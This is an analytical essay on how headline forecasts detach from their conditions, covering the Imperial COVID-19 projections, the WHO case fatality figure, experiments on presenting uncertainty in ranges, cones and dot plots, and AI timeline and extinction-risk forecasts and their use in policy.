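On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on how to limit deaths from COVID-19. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain, and 2.2 million in the United States, if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behaviour, a scenario they called "unlikely".

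A rough version of the calculation needs only three numbers. The model had 81 percent of the population catching the virus and about 0.9 percent of those infected dying. For a population of 65 million,

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

The model's total was somewhat higher because it worked through the population by age and household.

The figure of 510,000 deaths also depended on the assumption that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average. With 2.0 the model gave 410,000 deaths, and with 2.6 it gave 550,000. The assumption that nobody would react made far more difference. In the model, isolating the sick and shielding the elderly cut the total to around 250,000, and the strictest packages of measures, which included closing schools, kept it well below 50,000 over two years.

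On 25 March, two days after the British government ordered people to stay at home, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below about 20,000 with the new restrictions. Some commentators reported this as a retreat from the earlier figure of half a million. Ferguson replied the next day that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed. The two figures assumed different conditions, so both could have been right.

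The 510,000 figure and its American counterpart were estimates of deaths without restrictions. The actual death tolls under restrictions can't directly refute those estimates or show that the restrictions account for the whole difference. Critics have still compared 510,000 with the actual toll and called the model a failure, while President Trump used the American figure to claim credit for saving about two million lives.

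Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths is easier to test, because the government did impose the restrictions. It was too low, as British hospitals alone had recorded more than 20,000 deaths by late April. In the *BMJ* later that year, Ken Rice and colleagues reported that the Imperial model would have forecast the first wave well if it had been run on the assumption that each infected person infected about 3.5 others. The main fault in the original estimate was therefore the assumption that the virus spread more slowly than it did.

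The timing suggests that the 510,000 figure did not change British policy, though many people credit it with doing so. By late February, the government's scientific advisers were already planning for a reasonable worst case in which 80 percent of the population caught the virus and 1 percent of those infected died, or roughly 530,000 deaths. Ministers did not order a lockdown for almost another month.

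A different result in the same report is more likely to have changed policy. Ferguson and colleagues found that even the best attempt to slow the epidemic without suppressing it would need about eight times as many intensive care beds as the country could provide. They wrote that they had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after getting better data from Italy and Britain. In their October 2021 review, two House of Commons committees also gave a large role to the realisation in mid-March that the health service would be overwhelmed. The modelling probably helped change policy, but the total that made the headlines may have contributed little.

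The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had done "too little, too late". The inquiry cited modelling that put deaths in England's first wave about 23,000 lower if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. This figure is also conditional, and treating it as a count of avoidable deaths would be a similar mistake to the one people made with the 510,000 figure.

### A death rate of 3.4 percent, but of whom?

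On 3 March 2020, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that about 3.4 percent of people with reported COVID-19 cases had died, and that seasonal flu generally kills far fewer than 1 percent of those infected. The COVID-19 figure was a share of confirmed cases rather than of all infections, so the comparison made COVID-19 look deadlier relative to flu than it was. News reports often shortened his statement to a "death rate" of 3.4 percent.

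Many people with mild infections never got tested. Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus, 200 of them test positive, and 7 die:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case fatality | 7 ÷ 200 | 3.5% |
| Infection fatality | 7 ÷ 1,000 | 0.7% |

Both percentages are correct, but anyone who applies the first to the whole population will expect five times too many deaths.

A second error can make the crude death rate too low. People die some time after they test positive, so in a growing epidemic today's deaths come from an earlier, smaller group of cases. If cases double every week and deaths follow two weeks after a positive test, the eventual death rate among confirmed cases is four times the crude figure. The WHO figure needed a much smaller correction, because most cases up to then were in China, where the outbreak had already slowed.

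Later that month, Robert Verity and colleagues corrected for both problems in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. They estimated that about 1.4 percent of cases in China, and about 0.7 percent of all infections, were fatal.

The 3.4 percent figure seems to have had little effect on the main projections. Before Tedros spoke, Britain's planners were assuming that 1 percent of infections would be fatal, and Imperial used 0.9 percent. In the United States, the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci told Congress on 11 March that counting mild and symptomless infections would probably bring the rate down to about 1 percent, still about ten times the rate for flu.

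The day after Tedros's statement, Trump called the 3.4 percent death rate "a false number" on Fox News and said his hunch was that the true rate was well under 1 percent. He had a point that the figure missed mild cases, but he used it to suggest that the danger was small. Even a death rate of 0.7 percent would mean more than 1.8 million American deaths if 80 percent of the country caught the virus.

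### How far the comparison with AI goes

These mistakes closely resemble those made with AI forecasts. Treating 510,000 as a prediction ignores its condition, as does repeating FRI's 2050 without "if it happens before 2100". Applying 3.4 percent to everyone infected uses a figure for one group to describe another, much as Harris credited an answer from 162 people to over 700. People who cited "12 years" as the time left before the end of the world misread a milestone in a set of scenarios, as *Inc.* did with the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

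The 510,000 figure also shows what could happen to a forecast of AI catastrophe if governments acted on it. If they imposed strict rules and no catastrophe followed, critics could say the forecasters had been wrong, and supporters could say the rules had worked. Nobody could settle the argument unless the forecasters had also given the probability of catastrophe with the rules in place.

The comparison with AI forecasts is weaker when it comes to correcting a bad number. Researchers replaced the 3.4 percent figure within weeks because they could test more people and count deaths in many places. Rice and colleagues could rerun the Imperial model with a different rate of spread and check the result against the epidemic that followed. No AGI forecast has yet had an outcome that everyone accepts, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

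Climate sensitivity, like the date of AGI, can't be checked against an observed outcome, because nobody has watched the climate settle after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues note that every measure of sensitivity describes a hypothetical scenario. But climate scientists can use physics to calculate how cold the last ice age should have been if sensitivity were 2 or 5 °C, and then compare the answers with traces of the ancient climate. AI forecasters have no comparable theory that connects today's evidence to the date of AGI. They can check parts of their models against later data, as with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, but two forecasters who accept the same data can still disagree by decades about the date it implies.

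AI also has no body with the IPCC's long record of publishing a range, giving it a probability and revising both. The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts first published in full in January 2025, reviews the evidence but doesn't give an agreed date for AGI. The IPCC couldn't stop people from turning 2030 into a doomsday, but anyone who doubted the slogan could look up what the scientists had written, whereas the only source for "a 10 percent chance of extinction" may be a post on X.

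## Controlled tests of ranges, charts and wording

The climate and pandemic figures lost their conditions even though the scientists had published ranges or assumptions alongside them. To try to avoid this, a forecaster can add a range, draw a chart or choose different words. Experiments on these formats mostly examine the start of detachment, when the first reader either notices the uncertainty or misses it. A few also examine anchoring, but none tests persistence or policy effect.

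### Does a range cost trust?

Experts and journalists often leave ranges out because they fear readers will trust the number less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The researchers randomly varied how the text presented its main number, and readers then rated it on seven-point scales:

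| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 |
| Number with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 |
| Number with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower | 5.82 | 3.51 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the small fall in trust was not statistically significant. Across the four online experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number (d = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number more, with an effect of −0.55. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure as much as other readers did.

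Lower trust isn't always a bad result. Van der Bles and her colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised a number was uncertain have good reason to trust it a little less once they learn that it is. Readers should trust a risk percentage less if the forecaster made it up in a few seconds.

Halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. This resembles the variance neglect that Vivalt and Coville found among aid officials. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty either. In the experiment that compared a range printed beside the central number with a range that replaced it, only the replacement significantly reduced trust.

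These experiments used statistics about the past and present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. In May 2020 they told some of their 2,309 British participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week. Some of them also saw the range, 371 to 1,081. The range didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make the forecast seem more uncertain either (3.94 with it, 3.99 without). People may already have assumed that a forecast is uncertain, since even without a range they rated it as less certain than a figure for the past week. If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, adding a range will do little to reduce their trust, but it may also do little to make them see the forecast as uncertain.

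People can also react to ranges in opposite ways that an average doesn't show. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental health risks found that 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Better decisions about icy roads

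People can make better choices when they are given probabilities, even if they don't describe the uncertainty well. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported this for weather forecasts in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014) describes an experiment of this kind in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

In the experiment, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter days. Each day they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or pay nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting is the better bet when

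probability of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000

or when the probability is above about 16.7 percent. One group saw only the expected overnight low, such as 35°F. Others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a number of days out of 100, or a computer's recommendation to salt or not.

LeClerc measured how far each student's choices fell short of the best possible ones, in expected dollars per day:

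| Forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 |
| Temperature and "20% chance" | $223 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 |
| Temperature only | $330 |

Both groups with probabilities did significantly better than the group with only a temperature, while the group with recommendations did not. Compared with the temperature-only group, students who saw percentages more often left the roads unsalted when they should have salted them (65 percent against 51 percent), so the probabilities didn't simply make people more cautious. The students presumably made this mistake on days when it was cheap. At a 20 percent chance of freezing, not salting costs on average only $200 more than salting, while at 50 percent it costs $2,000 more.

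The conference abstract *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports that probabilities also increased trust. The surveys by van der Bles and Kerr found no increase, perhaps because their participants never saw a number turn out wrong. The students in the weather study saw the actual temperature after every forecast, so "35°F" without a probability soon looked unreliable.

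The results in the table come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. When the less accurate ones came first, the advantage of seeing probabilities disappeared. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that people don't need higher education to benefit from probabilities, so officials could probably use them too. But officials have no series of 120 AGI forecasts and outcomes to learn from.

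### Both ends of a range can anchor

Ranges may also create anchors. Ames and Mason (2015), in *Tandem Anchoring*, ran five studies of negotiators who open with a range instead of a single number. They found that the higher end of the range often had an influence, as well as the lower end. The usual advice had been to avoid ranges, on the assumption that an employer who hears "$70,000 to $75,000" will pay attention only to the $70,000.

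The Association for Psychological Science's *Offering a Range of Numbers Can Lead to an Edge in Negotiations* describes one study in which 596 people played either a hiring manager or a job candidate and received a salary proposal from the other side. People who received a range thought the other side would hold out for a higher salary than did people who received a single number. Ranges that started at the target and went up drew the highest counteroffers. Part of that advantage could come from mentioning a higher number, but ranges centred on the target also brought some benefit.

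Ames and Mason give two explanations. People treat both ends of a range as information about what the other side will accept, and they feel that an extreme counteroffer to a flexible-sounding request would be rude. Politeness shouldn't matter to an official reading a forecast, but the information might. If so, changing "5 to 15 percent" to "5 to 40 percent" would raise her estimate and make her less sure of it. The higher estimate could be reasonable, because the higher upper end may reflect a higher average risk.

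The comparison is uncertain because the most successful offers had ends within about 20 percent of each other, and very wide ranges worked less well. Toby Ord's range for existential catastrophe from AI is roughly 3 to 30 percent, so its top is ten times its bottom.

### The hurricane cone, with and without its line

Weather forecasters have tested the effect of removing the central estimate from a chart. The US National Hurricane Center draws a "cone of uncertainty" around the expected path of a storm's centre. It sets the cone's width at each point in time to cover two-thirds of its forecast errors from the past five years, so the storm's centre should fall outside the cone about a third of the time.

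In August 2004, Hurricane Charley hit the Florida coast near Fort Myers, although the line in the middle of the forecast cone pointed to Tampa Bay. NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a literature review for the US weather agency, reports that interviewers spoke to about 100 people around Fort Myers and Punta Gorda. More than 90 percent said they had heard that the storm would hit Tampa and hadn't realised it could affect them until it was too late to prepare. The Hurricane Center removed the line from the default version of the cone on its website in 2009, but after Hurricane Matthew in 2016 officials still found people focusing on the "skinny black line".

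Experiments give conflicting evidence about the line:

- Wu, Lindell and colleagues, in *Effects of track and threat information on judgments of hurricane strike probability*, asked 162 students how likely imaginary storms were to hit each of eight areas. Their answers were much the same whether they saw the line, the cone or both.
- In a simulation by Robert Meyer and colleagues that the NOAA review describes, people who saw the line prepared more than people who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.
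- Collins (2013), in *Risk Perception and Hurricane Preparedness*, found that people prepared less when the line missed their area, but no more than a group without a line when it crossed their area. He called the results preliminary.

So the interviews after Charley may overstate the effect of the line itself. Many people probably heard "Tampa" from a broadcaster or a neighbour, and removing the line from the chart wouldn't have prevented that.

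People can also mistake the edge of the cone for the limit of the danger. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to evacuate a town. With a cone, most evacuated if the town was inside it and few did if it was outside, with a sharp drop at the boundary. With moving dots showing possible paths, evacuation rates fell gradually with distance. A reader of "AGI between 2030 and 2040" could likewise treat 2029 as safe.

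According to PreventionWeb, people who saw a cone tended to think the storm itself was growing. Showing possible paths as separate lines reduced this misunderstanding, but when a line happened to cross the place people were asked about, it biased their judgment.

### Dot plots and fan charts

A quantile dot plot divides a distribution into equally likely outcomes that a reader can count. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5 percent chance. The invented AGI forecast near the start of this report would look like this:

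| Period | Dots |
|---|---|
| 2026 | ●● |
| 2027 | ●●● |
| 2028 | ●● |
| 2029 | ●● |
| 2030 | ●● |
| 2031 | ● |
| 2032 | ● |
| 2033 to 2040 | ●●●● |
| Later or never | ●●● |

Five of the plot's 20 dots fall in 2026 or 2027, so a reader can see that the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is about 25 percent (the exact figure is 23 percent). The plot also has a place for "never".

Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced quantile dot plots in 2016 to show predicted bus arrival times. People's probability estimates varied less with dot plots than with smooth curves, by a factor of about 1.15. Michael Fernandes, Kay and others then paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018) reports that people with 50-dot plots earned 97 percent of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage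 points more than people with no information about uncertainty.

A dot plot shows how spread out the outcomes are, but not how much the forecaster trusts the model behind them. In the experiment reported in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people saw dot plots with or without a statement of the forecaster's confidence. They made more cautious decisions when the forecaster was less sure, and took more risk than was optimal when they got no statement. Some people's decisions didn't change with the forecaster's confidence.

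Central banks use a different chart for the same purpose. The Bank of England has published fan charts since 1996, with shaded bands that spread out around its inflation forecast. Together, the bands are meant to contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. In an April 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that it drop the charts and publish alternative scenarios instead. His recommendation was an expert's judgment, not an experimental result. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little attention from the public.

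For *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (2021), Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen ran an experiment in which participants repeatedly forecast inflation in a simulated economy. Participants who saw the central bank's forecast as a single number disagreed less and made smaller errors than those who also saw a band of uncertainty around it. But in this simulation, as in real economies, expected inflation affected actual inflation, so agreeing on a number helped make it come true. Agreement among officials doesn't make a forecast date for AGI more accurate in the same way.

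### "Very likely" with and without a number

Readers attach different probabilities to words such as "likely." The IPCC tried to solve this by defining its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues tested how well this works with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and reported the results in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014).

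Some participants read sentences from IPCC reports and could consult the IPCC's table defining its probability terms. Others read the same sentences with the numerical range printed after each term. Both groups gave estimates closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, but those who saw the ranges in the sentences came closer to the definitions and distinguished better between the terms. A separate table of definitions evidently doesn't help readers much.

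Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" gave readers even less to go on than the IPCC's bare terms.

### Considering the opposite

A reader can also try to resist a number after hearing it. In a technique called "consider the opposite", people think of reasons an anchor might be wrong before they make their own estimate. The theory of selective accessibility holds that anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind. If so, the technique should help people recall some of the opposing facts they would otherwise overlook.

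Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested the technique in 2000 by taking a used car to 60 German mechanics and dealers. They mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks and asked for an estimate. The experts who heard the higher number valued the car about 1,000 marks higher on average. When the researchers first asked for arguments against the number, the gap fell to about 350 marks. Dividing each gap by the 2,200 marks between the anchors gives an anchoring index of about 0.45 without the technique and 0.16 with it.

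This is a large reduction in a small study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weaker anchoring in studies with debiasing, but that result covers debiasing interventions in general. Debiasing also seemed to help in the legal studies, but Bystranowski and colleagues, as quoted by Palo Alto University, considered the data too scarce to base policy on. They saw promise in giving judges a relevant starting number, such as the average award in similar cases, but no such average exists for AI catastrophe.

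The technique takes more work than a general warning about anchoring, which made no difference in Röseler's replications. A committee could ask each member to write down why a witness's 10 percent estimate might be too high and why it might be too low. Asking only for reasons against the estimate could lead members to give too little weight to a witness who knows more than they do.

### What the next person hears

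The tests of ranges, cones, dot plots and IPCC terms all measured what the first reader understood or decided, but most officials hear AI forecasts second-hand. In their first experiment, van der Bles and her colleagues asked participants to recall the number they had read a few minutes earlier, but not to repeat it to somebody else.

Broadcasters' use of the hurricane cone gives some idea of what happens next. According to the NOAA review, many show the cone or their own version of it, and because it confuses viewers, they also use tone and body language to indicate how sure they are. Others convey as little uncertainty as possible. Public officials supplement the cone by calling forecasters they trust to ask about the uncertainty. An official who gets an AI forecast from a colleague could do the same, if the colleague remembers where it came from.

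The format that best conveys uncertainty to first readers may not be the one that best preserves it when people repeat the forecast. In an invented example, 90 percent of people understand the uncertainty in a chart, but only 30 percent of those who understand it pass it on successfully, because they have to turn the picture into words. For a short range such as "5 to 20 percent", 70 percent understand the uncertainty and 80 percent of those pass it on. After two retellings, the uncertainty survives in about 8 percent of cases with the chart (0.9 × 0.3²) and about 45 percent with the range (0.7 × 0.8²). The real percentages could favour the chart.

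Researchers could compare formats using retelling chains like those of Moussaïd and colleagues, randomly assigning the first reader in each chain a single number, a range, a dot plot or a defined term. They could then ask the third or fourth person in each chain for the lowest and highest values they considered plausible, to see which format preserved the uncertainty.

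## What AI forecasters have tried, and whether to publish a number at all

Most of those format experiments were about statistics, icy roads and hurricanes. AI forecasters have changed how they present their numbers, mostly without testing whether the changes work. The later history of those numbers is evidence about detachment, but not about anchoring or effects on policy. Some critics think probabilities of human extinction shouldn't guide policy at all, however they are presented.

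### Correcting a famous year

After newspapers treated *AI 2027* as a confident prediction, AI Futures Project added a paragraph about the authors' uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also published a table that separates the modal year, the median date and the date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Journalists kept attributing Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, so the project also changed the first forecast shown on its model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

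The foreword puts the caveat where more people will see it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had already disclosed, but only in a footnote to *AI 2027*, that their median was somewhat later than the story's dates and that the story showed "something like our mode".

The table also lists the model's output separately from the forecasters' own views. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's output, while his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier. A reporter who presented the model's dates as Lifland's opinion would have got both wrong. But readers have to scroll sideways to see the whole table and look up the milestones in footnotes, so it is more useful for checking a news story than for writing one.

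The new default should reduce misattribution. It probably also means visitors now see an earlier date first, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about four years before Lifland's.

None of these changes affects what forecasters say in interviews. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", though his median for AGI at the time was 2028. "Or so" may cover the difference, but a reporter who wrote "2027" had some support from Kokotajlo's own words.

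The few later examples don't show whether reporting has improved. In a footnote citing the group's clarification, Sarma and colleagues at RAND write that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. According to the clarification, his median had already changed from 2027 in February and reached the end of 2029 by August. The footnote is roughly right about the change over the whole year but exaggerates how much of it happened in the last few months.

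The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* correctly explains that the scenario is a recommendation to delay superintelligence, not a prediction. But someone who sees only the two scenarios' titles might conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

### Bounds and broad timelines

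Karnofsky defended Cotra's model as a way to bound the date of transformative AI. A bound can be useful even if the central estimate is unreliable. For example, an official deciding whether to start a ten-year safety programme may only need to know that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a few decades.

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should give up single dates and plan for a wide range. His own 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

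Ord gives two reasons for such a broad forecast. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume many equally capable people are wrong. Second, many of those people have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, considers 2028 the most likely year for AGI but gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then. His 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

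Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| Term | Probability that AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the distribution. The difference between 2027 and 2030 also matters to anyone deciding what the current administration needs to finish, because the two dates fall in different presidential terms. The table is therefore evidence against the remark by Sarma and colleagues that this difference has "limited operational consequence".

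According to Ord, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without AGI, because so many in the media reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

A wide range could give officials an excuse to do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to pick whichever date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The comparison explains why the minister would be wrong but wouldn't stop him from choosing that way. The table of presidential terms might work better than a bare range, since a minister who prefers a late date would see the 28 percent he was ignoring.

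One account of Ord's forecast included his range, but another omitted it. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* recommended his essay and gave the full range of 3 to 100 years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord argues for broad timelines, but its list of his views includes "Transformative AI is likely a decade away". That is fairly close to Ord's median of 2038, but the list doesn't give his range.

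### RAND's scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Language models drafted most of their report. The researchers directed the models, checked the text and citations, and take responsibility for any errors. They disclose that the drafts sometimes overstated how confident sources were, a form of detachment that reviewers had to correct.

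The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis, though they watched for blind spots the models might share.

RAND rates specific timeline predictions "low" for robustness, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and small changes in a model's inputs can move the date a lot. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates "high". These ratings describe how consistent and independent the forecasts are, not how accurate they are, so it would be wrong to report that RAND rates AGI dates as inaccurate.

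Much of the report's policy advice doesn't depend on picking a date. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before it is sold. Support for research and talent should continue whatever the forecasts say. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable job losses if the government has already built the programmes. Forecasts still matter somewhat, because the researchers want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

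They also suggest that officials revise scenarios that assume AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers would prompt a review, not an automatic response. The researchers note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years without any dramatic change in policy.

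A trigger has an advantage over a date because an official can observe it, but a trigger such as "more than half of AI research" needs a definition as much as AGI does. If AI does 80 of a team's 100 tasks, and those tasks used to take 40 percent of its hours, the team has passed the trigger by tasks but not by hours. AI companies have the best data, and they also have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Without an agreed measure, "50 percent automated" could become another headline figure.

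Regular revision is a simpler safeguard. The International AI Safety Report, for example, published two updates in late 2025 because AI was advancing too quickly for its annual schedule. When a report's editions are dated and appear regularly, readers can at least tell when they are using an old one.

### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology). They think governments that restrict people's freedom owe them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but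 none of these exists for extinction from AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has seen a superintelligent AI escape control, and the extinction of animal species is little help in predicting whether one will. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that nuclear escalation also lacks clear comparable cases, yet people still have to consider its probability. Her reply shows that officials can't avoid judging such risks, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

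The point about theory is harder to answer. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size, and they have thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. Models of AI based on computing power rest on much weaker assumptions, and they estimate when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether people will lose control of it.

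Forecasters disagree widely when they have no past cases or theory to work from. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the chart.

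Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. It would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

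This conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck, and because only 1 percent of the questions help distinguish them. If both answered the same 800 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, the first forecaster would have roughly a 95 percent chance of scoring better. About four of the events should happen, and the first forecaster's probabilities add up to about four, while the second's add up to eight.

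Organisers could run such a test on rare events that happen soon enough to score, such as bank failures. Distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance would still take tens of thousands of questions. The test would weaken the objection about scoring but not the one about past cases, because skill at predicting bank failures might not carry over to predicting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they don't measure the bias. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Someone could instead argue that AI companies should have to prove their products safe.

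They also predict, though they have not shown, that the tournament's published medians will act as "a powerful anchor" in later tournaments. Organisers reward participants for predicting one another's answers, so an old median is an obvious starting point. As in Morris and Shin's model, this can happen without anyone being biased.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused the two of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. But they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to using these particular estimates in policy. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, as long as forecasters explain their methods and evidence. They also think forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects can be useful.

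Aryeh Englander raised a better objection in a comment on the newsletter's former site, AI Snake Oil. He asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but Englander wants policies that also help if it is high.

### What words can hide

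Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people turn numbers back into vague impressions. The example also shows why numbers are useful, since few people would have guessed 15 percent if she had said only that she was an optimist.

Numbers can also expose inconsistent beliefs, as an example of Hickman's does by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes

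0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure for the total risk. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead of giving numbers, nobody could have found the mistake.

People can also score numeric forecasts. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote her reply, describes its forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Their Brier scores are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. Nobody can score President Biden's statement on 28 January that an invasion was a "distinct possibility". One successful forecast is weak evidence of skill, and the advantage of being able to score numbers largely disappears for forecasts of extinction.

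A forecaster could publish a range with no central estimate, but readers who need one number will choose their own, perhaps the midpoint or the end that suits them. If the forecaster adds a central figure, readers may ignore the range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a headline figure of 1.6 percent for the risk of an AGI catastrophe, then warns that "means are misleading" and recommends a diagram of the distribution instead, but the 1.6 percent is much easier to repeat than the diagram.

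### When the difference between 1 and 20 percent matters

Whether a decision needs a precise probability depends on what the government is considering. Suppose it values preventing extinction at $100 trillion, and a monitoring programme would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

or if the risk is above 0.1 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the expected benefit is $100 billion, and at 20 percent it is $2 trillion. The government should fund the programme in both cases, so ministers who argue about which figure is right are wasting their time. For this decision, Dwyer was right to tell the New York council that the exact figure didn't matter.

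But the government also has to decide how much to spend in total. Suppose it could add more expensive measures:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the original risk removed | Worth funding if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Compulsory testing | $100 billion | 5% | 2% |
| Limits on the largest models | $500 billion | 5% | 10% |
| A long pause | $2 trillion | 5% | 40% |

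At a risk of 1 percent, the government should spend $10 billion. At 20 percent, it should fund the first three measures, for $610 billion. The tournament medians of 0.38 and 3 percent differ by a factor of eight, but using one instead of the other changes only the decision on compulsory testing.

The thresholds also depend on the value placed on preventing extinction. Doubling that value to $200 trillion halves every threshold. For people who consider the cost of extinction practically infinite, any risk above zero would justify every measure in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

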